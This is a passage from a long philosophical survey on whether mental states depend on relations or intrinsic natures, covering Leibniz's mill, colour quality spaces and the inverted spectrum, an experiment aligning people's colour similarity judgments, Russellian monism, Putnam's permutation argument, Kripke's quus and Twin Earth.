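| C | Two lines, both to dots with three lines |
| D | One line, to a dot with three lines |
| E | Two lines, one of them to a dot with no other line |
| F | One line, to a dot with two lines |

If somebody erased the letters, we could put them all back. With arrows instead of plain lines, two dots would be enough, since one would be at the arrow's tail and the other at its head.

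In *Asymmetry cannot solve the circularity/regress problem of property structuralism*, Busse (2022) accepts that Bird's claim about such structures can be rigorously proved, but argues that it doesn't answer the metaphysical question. A family tree may give each of six cousins a description that fits nobody else, but that doesn't make them who they are. Bird can consistently say that a power, unlike a cousin, has no nature beyond its position, but the diagram doesn't prove this. This view also commits Bird to denying that there could be two kinds of charge whose causal roles were perfect mirror images, since nothing in the structure would make them distinct.

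Yates (2018) suggests a compromise. He holds that basic physical properties are pure powers, individuated by their relations both to one another and to the qualitative properties that physical things realize. If he is right, a world whose basic properties are all powers can contain qualities.

### From things to mental states

A functionalist can accept Leibniz's principle without conceding anything. The principle concerns substantial things, whereas pain is a state of a thing. If the particles in a brain have inner natures, so does the matter whose activity plays the role of pain. "The tenant of the top-floor flat" describes a woman only by where she lives, but she still has a height. Similarly, "the state that skin damage causes" can name a state of something with absolutely intrinsic properties.

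Role functionalists can add that the abstract state they call pain has a basis in its realizer, so they can accept even Leibniz's claim that every extrinsic denomination has an intrinsic one as its basis.

Leibniz's principle does not imply that two creatures could be alike in all their internal and external relations and still differ mentally because their smallest parts had different inner natures. A critic of functionalism needs this premise or something like it. If we replaced every particle of the searching maze machine with one that had a different inner nature but the same causal relations, the machine would still have a map and search it for a route to the cheese.

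The extra premise is more tempting for experience than for maps. Russellian monists, who think the inner natures of matter help constitute experience, accept something like it. They have to defend it by appealing to what experience is like, because an argument about spheres can't establish it.

### The mill

Leibniz also had an argument specifically about minds. In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), he imagines enlarging a machine that can think and perceive, keeping its proportions, until we can walk around inside it as we would in a mill. We would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that we should look for perception in a simple substance and not in a machine.

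The visitor may not know what to look for. Someone walking around an enlarged copy of the searching machine would see pegs and levers, and nothing that looked like thinking about cheese. But a visitor who compared the pegs with the walls of the maze, and traced their effects on the wheels, would discover a map. This answers Leibniz if perceiving is representing things and using the representation. It is less convincing about the look of yellow, because the visitor wouldn't obviously learn what yellow looks like by tracing more levers.

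The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article finds a more careful argument in Leibniz's other writings:

1. A perception represents many things in a single true unity.
2. Nothing divisible is a true unity.
3. Matter is infinitely divisible.
4. So matter can't form a true unity, and can't explain perception.

A functionalist will deny that the perceiver must be a unity in this strict sense. Jones's belief that it is raining and his memory of an open window belong to one mind because they work together to make him worry about the carpet, and states of different parts of a brain can work together in this way. Leibniz appeals to our awareness of a single "I", but we could be aware of ourselves as one thing and still have parts. Kant made a similar criticism elsewhere in the *Critique*, where, as Gutiérrez-García notes, he attacked attempts to prove from the nature of thought that the self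 is simple.

Even if the argument from unity worked, it wouldn't help someone who wants to explain the mind by the inner natures of particles. A brain contains many particles, and Leibniz's objection to building one perceiver out of many parts applies whether or not those parts have inner natures.

### Perception as expression

Leibniz defined perception as the expression of many things in one. He had explained in 1678 that one thing expresses another if relations in the first correspond to relations in the second, so that we can learn about the second by studying the first. A drawing on a flat page can express a solid body, and an equation can express a circle without looking like one. By this definition, the searching machine's map expresses its maze. The perceptions that Leibniz thought must underlie all relations therefore represent the world by sharing its structure.

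A monad's perceptions can be absolutely intrinsic to it even if they have a rich structure of their own. A property fails to be absolutely intrinsic only if it reduces to relations among a thing's parts, and a monad has no parts. So an absolutely intrinsic property can have structure, and anyone who thinks that the look of yellow is a simple quality goes beyond what Leibniz's principle requires.

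Scholars also disagree about whether a monad's own nature determines what its perceptions are about. On Bennett's reading, Paris's inner states count as thoughts about Helen only because of further facts about Helen. *Leibniz's Hyper-Reductionism* treats perception as an absolute property of the perceiver alone.

*Leibniz's Theory of Universal Expression Explicated* (Maunu 2020) describes Leibniz's thesis that each substance expresses all the others from its own viewpoint. If so, Paris expresses Helen, but also the Moon and every grain of sand on the beach at Troy, so expression alone can't make his thought be about her in particular. Leibniz adds that we perceive some things more distinctly than others, but Bennett doubts that Leibniz can give a decent account of distinctness.

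## Experience as a place in a structure or as an intrinsic quality

An experience such as seeing yellow is the best candidate for a mental state that depends on the inner nature of matter. Structuralists about experience deny that such an experience depends on it. They hold that yellow looks as it does because of how it resembles and differs from every other colour, much as seven is the whole number between six and eight. Their opponents think yellow can resemble orange only because each colour already has a look of its own.

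### Quality spaces

A quality space is a map of experiences in which more similar experiences lie closer together. To draw one for colours, a researcher shows people pairs of coloured patches, asks how different the two patches in each pair look, and places a point for each colour so that the distances match the answers as closely as possible. The answers also determine how many dimensions the map needs. Three shades that differ by 3, 4 and 7 fit on a line, but three that differ by 3, 4 and 5 form a triangle, which needs two dimensions. Colour maps usually have three dimensions (hue, vividness and lightness), with the hues arranged in a loop.

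A mixture of red and green light can look exactly like light of a single yellow wavelength, so two very different stimuli may share a point on the map, which therefore doesn't copy the physics of light. The American philosopher Austen Clark, in *Sensory Qualities* (1993), ordered qualities by what perceivers can tell apart. He used Nelson Goodman's test, which counts two matching patches as different in quality if some third patch matches only one of them. A colour's place on the map therefore depends on everything it does and doesn't match.

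David Rosenthal, another American philosopher, also identifies mental qualities by the discriminations they make possible, but he thinks they can occur unconsciously. A driver may brake at a red light without noticing its colour. For Rosenthal, the driver's state has its red quality because of its place in the quality space, and would become conscious only if the driver had a further thought about that state. Such a theory explains which quality an experience has, but needs a separate explanation of why the driver experiences anything.

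### Neurophenomenal structuralism

*How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* sets out the two basic claims of neurophenomenal structuralism. The first is that an experience of a particular red is what it is because of how much it differs from every other colour experience. The second is that these differences correspond systematically to differences among brain states. Lyre (2022), in *Neurophenomenal structuralism*, proposes that self-organised maps in the brain preserve the structure of quality spaces. He starts from relations in space and time to avoid Newman's problem.

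Lyre accepts that his view is holistic, so that each experience depends on all the others. Allen argues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that a difference at one point would then change relations throughout the structure. So if you and I saw red differently, we would see every other colour differently too. It seems odd that losing the ability to distinguish two greens should change how the sky looks. A structuralist can reply that the sky would look only slightly different, because blue's relations to most other colours would stay the same.

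The view also gives neuroscientists a test. Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) argue that brain activity is the proper correlate of an experience only if it preserves the similarities between experiences. They illustrate this with an experiment by Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger (2009), who scanned people's brains while they looked at colours. Brouwer and Heeger could identify the colours most accurately from activity in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but similar-looking colours produced the most similar activity only in two later areas, V4 and VO1. By Fink and colleagues' standard, V1 activity is therefore not the proper correlate of colour experience.

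Researchers can compare structures in this way without believing that structure is all there is to experience. Kob (2023), in *Exploring the role of structuralist methodology in the neuroscience of consciousness*, defends structuralism as a method partly because that philosophical claim may put sceptics off.

### Relabelling four colours

Suppose we ask someone to score how different each pair of four colours looks, from 0 (identical) to 10 (as different as possible). The table gives two invented sets of scores, each beside the scores we would get if red and green changed places.

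| Pair | Even scores | After the swap | Uneven scores | After the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and yellow | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Yellow and green | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Green and blue | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue and red | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Red and green | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Yellow and blue | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

Nobody could detect the swap from the even scores, but it changes four of the six uneven scores. If *d*(*x*, *y*) is the difference between two colours, a relabelling π is undetectable exactly when *d*(π(*x*), π(*y*)) = *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair, which means that π is a symmetry of the scores.

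Four colours can be relabelled in 24 ways, including the one that changes nothing. Eight of these preserve the even scores. Only the one that changes nothing preserves the uneven scores, because all six scores are different. For instance, only red is in both the pair that scores 6 and the pair that scores 7, so no other colour could take its place.

### The inverted spectrum

Block's example of the grass and the fire hydrants is a version of an old thought experiment, also found in John Locke, about two people whose colour experiences are systematically swapped. Philosophers have often used it against functionalism, because the two people's different experiences seem to play the same role.

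Symmetry limits how far such an exchange can go unnoticed. Suppose that Jones and Ann draw on the same stock of colour experiences and always agree about how different two samples look. Write *J*(*s*) for Jones's experience of a sample *s*, and *A*(*s*) for Ann's. If their answers reflect the differences between their experiences, then for any samples *s* and *t*:

*d*(*J*(*s*), *J*(*t*)) = *d*(*A*(*s*), *A*(*t*))

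Matching each of Jones's experiences to Ann's experience of the same sample is therefore a symmetry of the stock of experiences they share. If the only symmetry of that stock is the one that leaves every experience in place, Ann sees every sample exactly as Jones does.

Human colour space appears to have no other symmetry, as the American philosopher C. L. Hardin argued in *Color for Philosophers* (1988). The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, so someone with only those two colours swapped would see lemons as darker than cornflowers. People can also distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, so swapping red with green and blue with yellow would change the number of shades between each pair. A swap of red and green alone is harder to rule out, since vivid reds and greens can be equally light. But many people regard pale red, or pink,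 as a colour in its own right, whereas pale green is just a shade of green. This last difference may be partly due to language.

Even without a symmetry, some hidden differences remain possible. Ann might have a stock of experiences that Jones never has, arranged exactly as his are. In *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019), Kleiner calls such aspects of experience "non-collatable", meaning that no reasonable method could establish whether two people share them. If Ann's judgments don't track how things look to her, she might also give the same answers as Jones even though her experiences differ from one another in ways that his don't. She might have no colour experiences at all, or hers might all be shifted round the hue circle by too little for her scores to show it. Creatures whose colours did have a symmetry could have a completely undetectable inversion.

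Structuralists deny that Ann could have a different stock of experiences with the same arrangement, because they think the arrangement makes the experiences what they are. They can't derive this from the lack of symmetry, since someone who believes in intrinsic qualities can accept every step of the argument about Jones and Ann. But they still need it, because if human colours were like the even scores, every description of red by its relations would also fit green. A structuralist could then say that the two experiences differ, but not which one is the experience of red.

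### Matching colours without labels

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tested whether colours can be identified by their relations alone. Earlier researchers had usually compared people's similarity judgments by assuming that my experience of a red patch corresponds to yours. Kawakita and colleagues dropped this assumption and used a computer to search for the best correspondence, so my red could match your green, or something between your orange and your pink.

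They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who described themselves as colour-blind. They checked the second group's reports with an online version of the Ishihara test, in which people look for figures among coloured dots. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. No participant rated more than 162 pairs, so the team pooled the answers of 128 people at a time. For each pool, they placed the 93 colours in a 20-dimensional space and measured the distances between them.

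The computer then compared two pools by a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. In its basic form, the method looks for the weights Γ that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* in the first pool, *D*′ₖₗ is the distance between colours *k* and *l* in the second, and Γᵢₖ is the weight given to pairing *i* with *k*. A correspondence fits well if colours that are far apart in one pool have partners that are far apart in the other. The sum does not depend on which patch produced which point. The researchers ran 200 searches for each comparison, kept the best-fitting result, and only then used the real colours to count the correct pairings.

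They repeated each kind of comparison with 20 random pairs of pools. The table gives the average share of colours for which the correct partner was the computer's first choice, or among its first three or five.

| Pools compared | First choice | First three | First five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
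| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Among people with typical vision, relations alone were usually enough to locate a colour to within a few shades. This is good evidence against any large symmetry in their judgments. If red and green could change places without altering the distances, a correspondence that swapped them would fit as well as the correct one, and the computer should have produced it in about half of the comparisons. But all 20 comparisons of typical pools gave matching rates well above chance.

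The failure to match typical and colour-blind pools is informative because their distances were fairly similar overall. In the comparison that Kawakita and colleagues describe in detail, the correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.88 for two typical pools. The colour-blind pool placed reds close to greens, and this local difference probably prevented a correct match. Some colours may still look the same to both groups, and only a holist will conclude that a colour-blind person's experience of blue must differ from everyone else's.

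Pooling data hides differences between individuals. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that they would need more than 4,000 ratings from each person to compare individuals reliably. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers used 58 colours to build a separate map for each participant and found that the maps vary. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), however, reports that colour structures changed surprisingly little with age, although children's use of colour words changes a great deal.

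None of this shows directly that two people have the same experience. If everyone in one pool had different experiences from those in the other pool, but arranged in the same way, and still gave the same answers, the matching rates would not change. Kawakita and colleagues therefore treat a structural match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences. They also warn that the ratings may partly reflect what people know about colours rather than how colours look.

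Their example of a match that isn't sufficient evidence of experience is a large language model, a program trained on text. They don't conclude that such models see colours, although the same method aligned the models' colour similarities with those of people with typical vision. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, the colour-blind group aligned with GPT-4 no better than chance, at 1.08%. The program thus resembled people with typical vision more closely than colour-blind people did, although colour-blind people do have colour experiences.

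A structuralist can reasonably answer that the structure that matters is how the states producing the similarity scores work together in perception, not the list of scores. *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) similarly argues that a structural match between brain and experience is not enough by itself. But the structuralist's answer takes the theory beyond quality spaces towards a full description of function or internal structure.

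### Whether likeness or quality comes first

Both sides agree that red resembles orange more than it resembles green, but they disagree about whether the way each colour looks explains these resemblances or is explained by them. Someone who believes in intrinsic qualities thinks that the looks of red and orange determine how alike they are, just as two people's heights determine which of them is taller. *Structure & Quality* (2025) takes this position. It defines structure as whatever abstract terms can describe completely, and quality as the ineffable, intrinsic properties we find in experience. On this account, qualities have a structure, but that structure depends entirely on the qualities.

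A structuralist will ask what is left of red once we take away its likeness to orange, its contrast with green and its place between pink and maroon. This is hard to answer, because people who try to describe red usually end up comparing it with something. But an intrinsic quality could exist even if it were impossible to put into words, so both sides would expect us to have difficulty describing it.

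*Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) offers a view between the two. It was written by supporters of integrated information theory, the mathematical theory of experience that Kleiner used as his main example. They first ask what elements make up an experience of space, time or an object, and what relations bind them. Then they look for causal relations within a system that have the same form. On this view quality is structure, but the structure belongs to the system and doesn't depend on an observer or anything else outside it. "Intrinsic" here has only its modest meaning, so such a structure would not satisfy Leibniz.

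### Chalmers's argument from structure and dynamics

The Australian philosopher David Chalmers has given the best-known argument that relations can't be enough for experience:

1. Physics describes only structure and dynamics, meaning how things stand to one another and how this changes over time.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, we can deduce only more truths about structure and dynamics.
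3. Some truths about what experiences are like are not truths about structure and dynamics.
4. So we can't deduce everything about experience from physics.

A possible objection to the second step is that relations can imply intrinsic properties, as when the relations among a ball's parts make it round. But properties like roundness, which depend on relations among a thing's parts, are only comparatively intrinsic, and Pereboom counts them as structural.

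Structuralists and functionalists disagree with Chalmers about the third step. One argument for this step is that a woman who had seen only black, white and grey could memorise every distance among the 93 colours. She would know which points lie near each other, but apparently not what a tomato looks like. A structuralist can reply that learning about a structure doesn't put her own brain into the corresponding state, so her first tomato should surprise her whichever side is right.

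Some philosophers go further and say that experience only seems to have a non-structural part. According to Closer To Truth's *Loorits's Structural Realism*, the philosopher Kristjan Loorits thinks this position can be defended if the seeming is real and arises from the perspective of the person having the experience. But by the time the science writer George Musser met him, Loorits had lost his enthusiasm for the idea that qualities are relational.

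Chalmers's fourth step is about what we can deduce. He uses the conceivability argument to reach a conclusion about what experience *is*. We can conceive of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody has any experience, so such a world is possible. Physical facts therefore don't necessitate experience, meaning that they could hold without it. *Russellian Monism and Ignorance of Non-structural Properties* (Mendelow 2023) explains that conceiving is a good guide to possibility only for someone who is fully rational and fully informed. A person who knows little mathematics may imagine that Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) is false, but that doesn't show it could be false.

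### Russellian monism

Russellian monists accept that structure is not enough for experience, but they use our ignorance to avoid concluding that experience is something over and above the physical world. Mendelow gives the view three claims:

- The physical sciences describe only the structural properties of physical objects.
- Physical objects also have non-structural properties.
- These non-structural properties, perhaps together with the structural ones, necessitate experience.

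The name comes from Bertrand Russell, who held that physics tells us only the structure of the world, a view Newman also criticised. If physics leaves out the inner natures of things, a world that matches ours in everything physics describes may still differ in those natures. We can conceive of such a world without experience. But because we don't know what those natures are, we don't know enough to conceive of a world that also shares them but lacks experience.

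In Pereboom's version, the non-structural properties are absolutely intrinsic ones, such as the perfect solidity that the classical atomists attributed to atoms. He supports the second claim with Leibniz's principle, but the third needs a separate defence.

### Whether inner natures necessitate experience

Mendelow argues against the third claim in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* without asking us to conceive of anything unknown. His first argument relies only on what it is for a property to be intrinsic. A sphere could exist entirely alone, so its being spherical doesn't necessitate that anything else has any properties. Twelve spheres could lie millions of kilometres apart or form a pyramid on a tennis court, so their being spherical doesn't necessitate that there is a pyramid. In general, he argues, the intrinsic properties of some objects don't by themselves necessitate properties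 of anything except those objects and their parts.

On Pereboom's view, the inner natures relevant to experience belong to things like protons and electrons. But human experiences belong to human beings, so the particles could have all their inner natures without any human experience existing.

Pereboom could say that some unknown intrinsic properties are exceptions and can produce experience however the particles are scattered. That would be a very large exception, since the particles of one brain could then be in different galaxies and still produce experience. A panpsychist could avoid this problem by identifying our experiences with those of our particles, but Pereboom rejects panpsychism.

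A better reply is to accept the conclusion and say that inner natures necessitate experience only in combination with structure. Twelve spheres together with the right spatial relations do necessitate a pyramid. Mendelow agrees that his first argument doesn't count against this reply, and many Russellian monists would gladly give it. But the reply means that even if inner natures matter, an account of experience must also describe how the brain is organised.

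Mendelow's second argument is against the combination. If absolutely intrinsic properties are to add what structure lacks, they must differ from comparatively intrinsic ones in some way that matters. He compares a brick made of perfectly solid atoms, whose solidity is absolutely intrinsic, with an ordinary brick, which is mostly empty space and is solid only because of relations among its particles. A hand cannot pass through either. Likewise, a sphere with parts and a sphere without parts have the same shape, and both will roll. Whether a property is absolutely intrinsic seems to make no difference to what it does, so it is hard to see why it should determine whether there is experience.

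Mendelow argues that a sphere with parts and a sphere without them need not differ in whether they can break. The parts might be impossible to separate, and a sphere without parts now might still break into pieces later. Leibniz's principle doesn't supply the missing difference either, because a property that makes a thing real independently of any mind need not help to produce an experience.

A stronger answer is that solidity and shape are only two examples, and that other absolutely intrinsic properties might have a feature, which Mendelow calls F, that lets them necessitate experience. He responds that F would then explain experience and that being absolutely intrinsic would add nothing. He also sees no reason why a comparatively intrinsic property couldn't have F, in which case structure would be enough for experience.

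Anyone who accepts the conceivability argument, as the Russellian monist does, should expect F to belong only to properties that relations can't produce. By Pereboom's definition, purely extrinsic properties necessitate every comparatively intrinsic one. If a comparatively intrinsic property had F by its nature, it would necessitate experience, and so the purely extrinsic properties would too. But the conceivability argument is supposed to show that purely extrinsic properties don't necessitate experience.

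This answers the charge that Pereboom's view is false, but even with this answer, calling a property absolutely intrinsic doesn't explain why it should produce experience. The explanation would have to come from F, which nobody has identified. The answer also depends on the conceivability argument, so it gives structuralists no independent reason to change their minds if they think a world with all our structure would have all our experiences.

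## What a thought is about

Ann can think about rain on a dry day, about Aristotle, or about electrons she will never see. Even if we knew what makes yellow look as it does, we would still have to explain how a state of her brain can be about rain, so that the weather makes it true or false. Philosophers call this feature of mental states intentionality, a term that covers beliefs and fears as well as intentions.

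### Content as a role in thinking

According to conceptual role semantics, a functionalist view, a concept gets its content from how the thinker uses it in perception, inference and the reasoning that leads to action. The American philosopher Gilbert Harman defends one version in a 1987 article, part of which appears in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*. In his view, words get their meanings from the thoughts they can express, thoughts get their contents from the concepts that make them up, and concepts get theirs from their roles. Harman assigns roles to concepts because most thoughts have no regular role. For example, the belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola has a clear content but no obvious use.

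The theory suits logical concepts best. A concept C means "and" if, for the thinker, *P* and *Q* together immediately and obviously imply C(*P*, *Q*), and C(*P*, *Q*) implies each of them in the same way. By the first condition Harman means, roughly, that someone who accepts *P* and *Q* and considers C(*P*, *Q*) is strongly disposed to accept it too. A concept N means "not" if N(*P*) is obviously inconsistent with *P*, anything else obviously inconsistent with *P* immediately implies N(*P*), and anything obviously inconsistent with N(*P*) immediately implies *P*.

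Colour concepts depend more on perception, but Harman thinks inference matters to them too. Someone with the concept of green can treat the colour as a sign that a fruit is unripe, and can infer that a red patch isn't green. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, having the concept of a vixen means being prepared to infer "vixen" from "female fox" and "mammal" from "vixen".

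A theory that defines a concept by its role in inference has to say which inferences count. Suppose you infer "dangerous" from "tiger" and I don't. Do we have different concepts of a tiger, or just different opinions about tigers? Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, calls this the crucial question. If only inferences that seem true by definition count, such as the one from "cat" to "animal", then "cat" and "dog" have the same role. If every inference counts, hardly any two people share a concept. Block hopes to replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity, but he doesn't say how to measure similarity.

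The American philosopher Hartry Field defined this more exactly. Two sentences have the same role for a thinker if the thinker considers them equally probable given any other sentence. But Harman calculated that reasoning this way would require about a billion probabilities to deal with thirty pieces of evidence, so nobody's reasoning can be much like this.

Suppose we had solved these problems and could list every inference Jones would ever make. The list would show how his "cat" thoughts connect to his other thoughts, but it might not show that they are about cats.

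### Exchanging Nana and Rex

Hilary Putnam argued that even if we know which of someone's sentences are true, we don't know what their words refer to. His permutation argument is easiest to follow in a world with only two things, a cat called Nana and a dog called Rex, who is chasing her. The language of this world has the names "Nana" and "Rex" and the predicates "is a cat" and "chases".

On the ordinary interpretation, each name refers to its owner, "is a cat" is true only of Nana, and "chases" is true only of Rex and Nana, in that order. A second interpretation swaps the two animals throughout, so "Nana" refers to Rex and "Rex" refers to Nana. "Is a cat" is then true only of Rex, as if it meant "is a dog", and "chases" is true only of Nana and Rex, in that order, as if it meant "is chased by".

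| Sentence | Meaning after the exchange | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nana is a cat | Rex is a dog | True | True |
| Rex is a cat | Nana is a dog | False | False |
| Rex chases Nana | Nana is chased by Rex | True | True |
| Nana chases Rex | Rex is chased by Nana | False | False |
| Nana chases Nana | Rex is chased by Rex | False | False |
| Rex chases Rex | Nana is chased by Nana | False | False |

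These are all the simple sentences in the language, and none of them changes its truth value. Longer sentences can't change either, because their truth depends on the simpler ones. "Nana is not a cat" is true exactly when "Nana is a cat" is false. "Something is a cat" was true because of Nana, and is now true because of Rex.

The method works in a world of any size. Let π be any one-to-one exchange of the things in it. If a name referred to *a*, it now refers to π(*a*). If a predicate was true of the things in a set *F*, it is now true of their replacements, π(*F*). Because π is one-to-one:

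π(*a*) ∈ π(*F*) if and only if *a* ∈ *F*

So a sentence that applies the predicate to the name keeps its truth value, and the same reasoning applies to pairs and relations.

Two colours could be swapped undetectably only if the similarities among colours were symmetrical, because those similarities stayed fixed. Nana and Rex are not symmetrical, since he chases her and she doesn't chase him. We can still swap what their names refer to, because we reinterpret "chases" as well.

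Putnam also showed how to reinterpret words while keeping a sentence's truth value the same in every possible situation, not only in the actual one. His example is "a cat is on a mat". Where a cat is on a mat and a cherry is on a tree, he takes "cat" to refer to cherries and "mat" to trees. Where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual meanings. In all other situations, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to quarks. Cherries don't sit on quarks, so the sentence is true in exactly the same situations as before.

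Jones makes the same inferences as before, because we changed only our account of what his words refer to. So if a concept's role consists only of its connections with other concepts, that role doesn't determine what the concept is about.

Harman would object that perception is also part of the role. Nana's arrival, unlike Rex's, causes Jones to think "Nana is here". Putnam replied that a theory of how causes determine reference is just more theory, so we can reinterpret "causes" along with everything else. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answered that under the proposal, what Jones refers to must actually stand in the right causal relation to him, whatever anyone means by "causes", and that it isn't enough for our *sentences* about causation to come out true.

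A sceptic can ask how the words in this answer get their own reference, and can ask the same about any further answer. Lewis comments that "truth is one thing, winning disputations is another". He thinks Putnam's argument does refute the idea that we settle what our words refer to just by deciding it, because any such decision would be another thought that needs interpreting. Putnam didn't accept that reference is wildly indeterminate either. According to PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, he used the threat of indeterminacy as an objection to metaphysical realism, which he defined as the view that even an ideal theory might be false.

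### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke found a similar problem about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he previously meant not addition but "quaddition", which *Primitive Normativity and Skepticism about Rules* (2011) defines as follows:

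- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

If Jones meant quaddition by "plus", he should now answer 5 to go on using the word as he did before. Every sum he has done fits both addition and quaddition. He can't settle the matter by saying he always meant the result of counting two heaps together, because the sceptic will ask what he meant by "counting". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* points out that the choice of 57 doesn't matter, since everyone has dealt with only finitely many numbers. It also quotes Paul Boghossian's observation that the argument depends on what it is to have content, regardless of what has it. The argument therefore applies to Jones's thoughts as well as his words.

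Jones's dispositions don't settle whether he meant addition. If he was disposed all along to say 125, that rules out quaddition as defined, but the sceptic can raise the limit. Let *N* be a number so long that Jones would die before he finished reading it, and define a new rule that agrees with addition below *N* and gives 5 otherwise. Beyond that limit he is disposed to give neither the sum nor 5, so his dispositions fit both rules. Appealing to what he would say with a bigger brain and a longer life doesn't help, because people with altered brains might do anything, and we can't stipulate that he would still mean addition without assuming what we set out to prove.

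The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists systematic errors as another problem for appeals to dispositions. If Jones often forgets to carry when adding, he is disposed to give some wrong answers. A theory that identified the rule he means with his dispositions would count those answers as right answers to a different question. The sceptic wants a fact about what Jones *ought* to say, but his dispositions seem to show only what he will say.

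Jones's internal structure helps settle whether he means addition, but only up to a point. Quaddition would require a check for whether a number has reached 57, and if he adds column by column and carries where necessary, his procedure has no such check. His internal structure can also show that forgetting to carry is a fault, if the rest of the procedure depends on carrying. But a limit at *N* needs no check, because Jones never gets that far. We still think he means addition, partly because it is the simpler rule, but its simplicity is not a fact about his internal structure.

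### Twin Earth

Putnam's Twin Earth story, from the 1970s, involves two people who are alike inside but live in different places, and it needs no odd meanings like quaddition. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is not H₂O but a compound Putnam calls XYZ. It tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone on either planet could tell the two liquids apart, Jones on Earth and his twin on Twin Earth both say "water is wet", but Jones is talking about H₂O and his twin about XYZ. If the twin visited Earth and called the Thames "water", he would be mistaken, although nobody could yet have found this out.

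Human bodies contain a great deal of water, so the two men can't be exact duplicates. Block's version avoids this problem. A teenager on Earth thinks that Michael Jackson struts, and her duplicate on Twin Earth has a thought she would put in the same words. But the Twin Earth singer can't strut, and a stuntman does it for him, so the first girl's thought is true and the second's is false. The truth of a thought depends only on its content and the relevant facts. The facts about who struts on both planets are the same for both thoughts, so their contents must differ, even though nothing in the girls' heads does.

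Putnam's conclusion was about the meanings of words. Tyler Burge extended it to beliefs, as Dierig explains in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited*. In Burge's version, a man on Earth believes that there is water within a kilometre of the Empire State Building. His twin has never come across water, so he has no beliefs about it. Burge had already argued that other people's use of a word affects what a thinker believes. Someone who can't tell elms from beeches can still wonder whether a tree is an elm, because he shares the word with experts who know the difference.

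Twin Earth therefore counts against the view that internal structure alone fixes what a thought is about. It also counts against the view that absolutely intrinsic properties alone do so, since we can suppose that the two girls' particles have the same inner natures. The maps in the duplicate maze machines were about different things for the same reason.

### The part inside the head

Many philosophers accept the story but think the twins also have something important in common. Block imagines that he and his twin are beside a swimming pool when they discover that their trousers are on fire. Both think "water puts out fires" and jump in. He calls what they share *narrow* content and identifies it with conceptual role inside the skin. *Wide* content depends on which things the thought is about and what it attributes to them, not on how the thinker represents them. The thoughts "Cicero makes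 speeches" and "Tully makes speeches" have the same wide content, because Cicero and Tully are the same man, but they differ in narrow content. Narrow content determines a referent only when combined with a setting, much as the meaning of "I" picks out a different person depending on who is speaking.

Block also argues that psychologists need narrow content. His example is a coach full of tourists from Earth and Twin Earth who don't differ in any relevant way in their genes or in anything that has ever stimulated their senses. Only half of them have beliefs about water. If that is a psychological difference, a psychologist would have to attribute it to something that has never affected anybody's body, which Block compares to action at a distance. The comparison seems unfair to Burge. Some of the tourists are uncles, and the births that made them uncles need not have affected their bodies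 either. There would be action at a distance only if the difference in reference made the tourists behave differently, and Burge doesn't need to claim that it does.

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor wondered whether narrow content is content at all. He accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", and Block agrees that taking colour away from redness doesn't leave colourless redness. Block replies that it hardly matters whether we call the inner factor "content", provided it helps to explain behaviour and reference. Fodor also joked that if the meaning of "Did Napoleon win at Waterloo?" were an instruction to look for a sentence in a library book, it wouldn't be a question about Napoleon. Block can accept this, because he doesn't claim that inner role determines what a thought is about. In his theory, the external factor connects the question with Napoleon.

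Harman prefers a single factor, a role that includes the thinker's dealings with things outside the head. Suppose an Earth astronaut lands in an ocean of XYZ and radios home, "Surrounded by water". Harman agrees with Putnam that the message is false, so he has to say that the role of "water" depends on what the astronaut *normally* deals with, not on what he is floating in. The role of "elm" has to include what goes on in the minds of experts. The role of "Aristotle", Block thinks, would have to include a chain of speakers going back over two thousand years. The difference between Harman's version and Block's seems mostly verbal, because if we divide such a role at the skin, the inside part is Block's inner factor and the outside part is very like an ordinary theory of reference.

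### Causes, history and natural kinds

On either version, something has to connect the inner role with the world. Many philosophers look for a causal or informational link, which Pautz calls a "tracking relation" in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* One proposal is that a state represents whatever it would vary with in ideal conditions. The restriction to ideal conditions allows for mistakes. On a dark night a cow may cause Jones to think "horse", but his thought isn't about horses-or-cows-in-the-dark. Fodor instead explained mistakes by arguing that cows cause "horse" thoughts only because horses do, whereas horses would still cause them if cows didn't.

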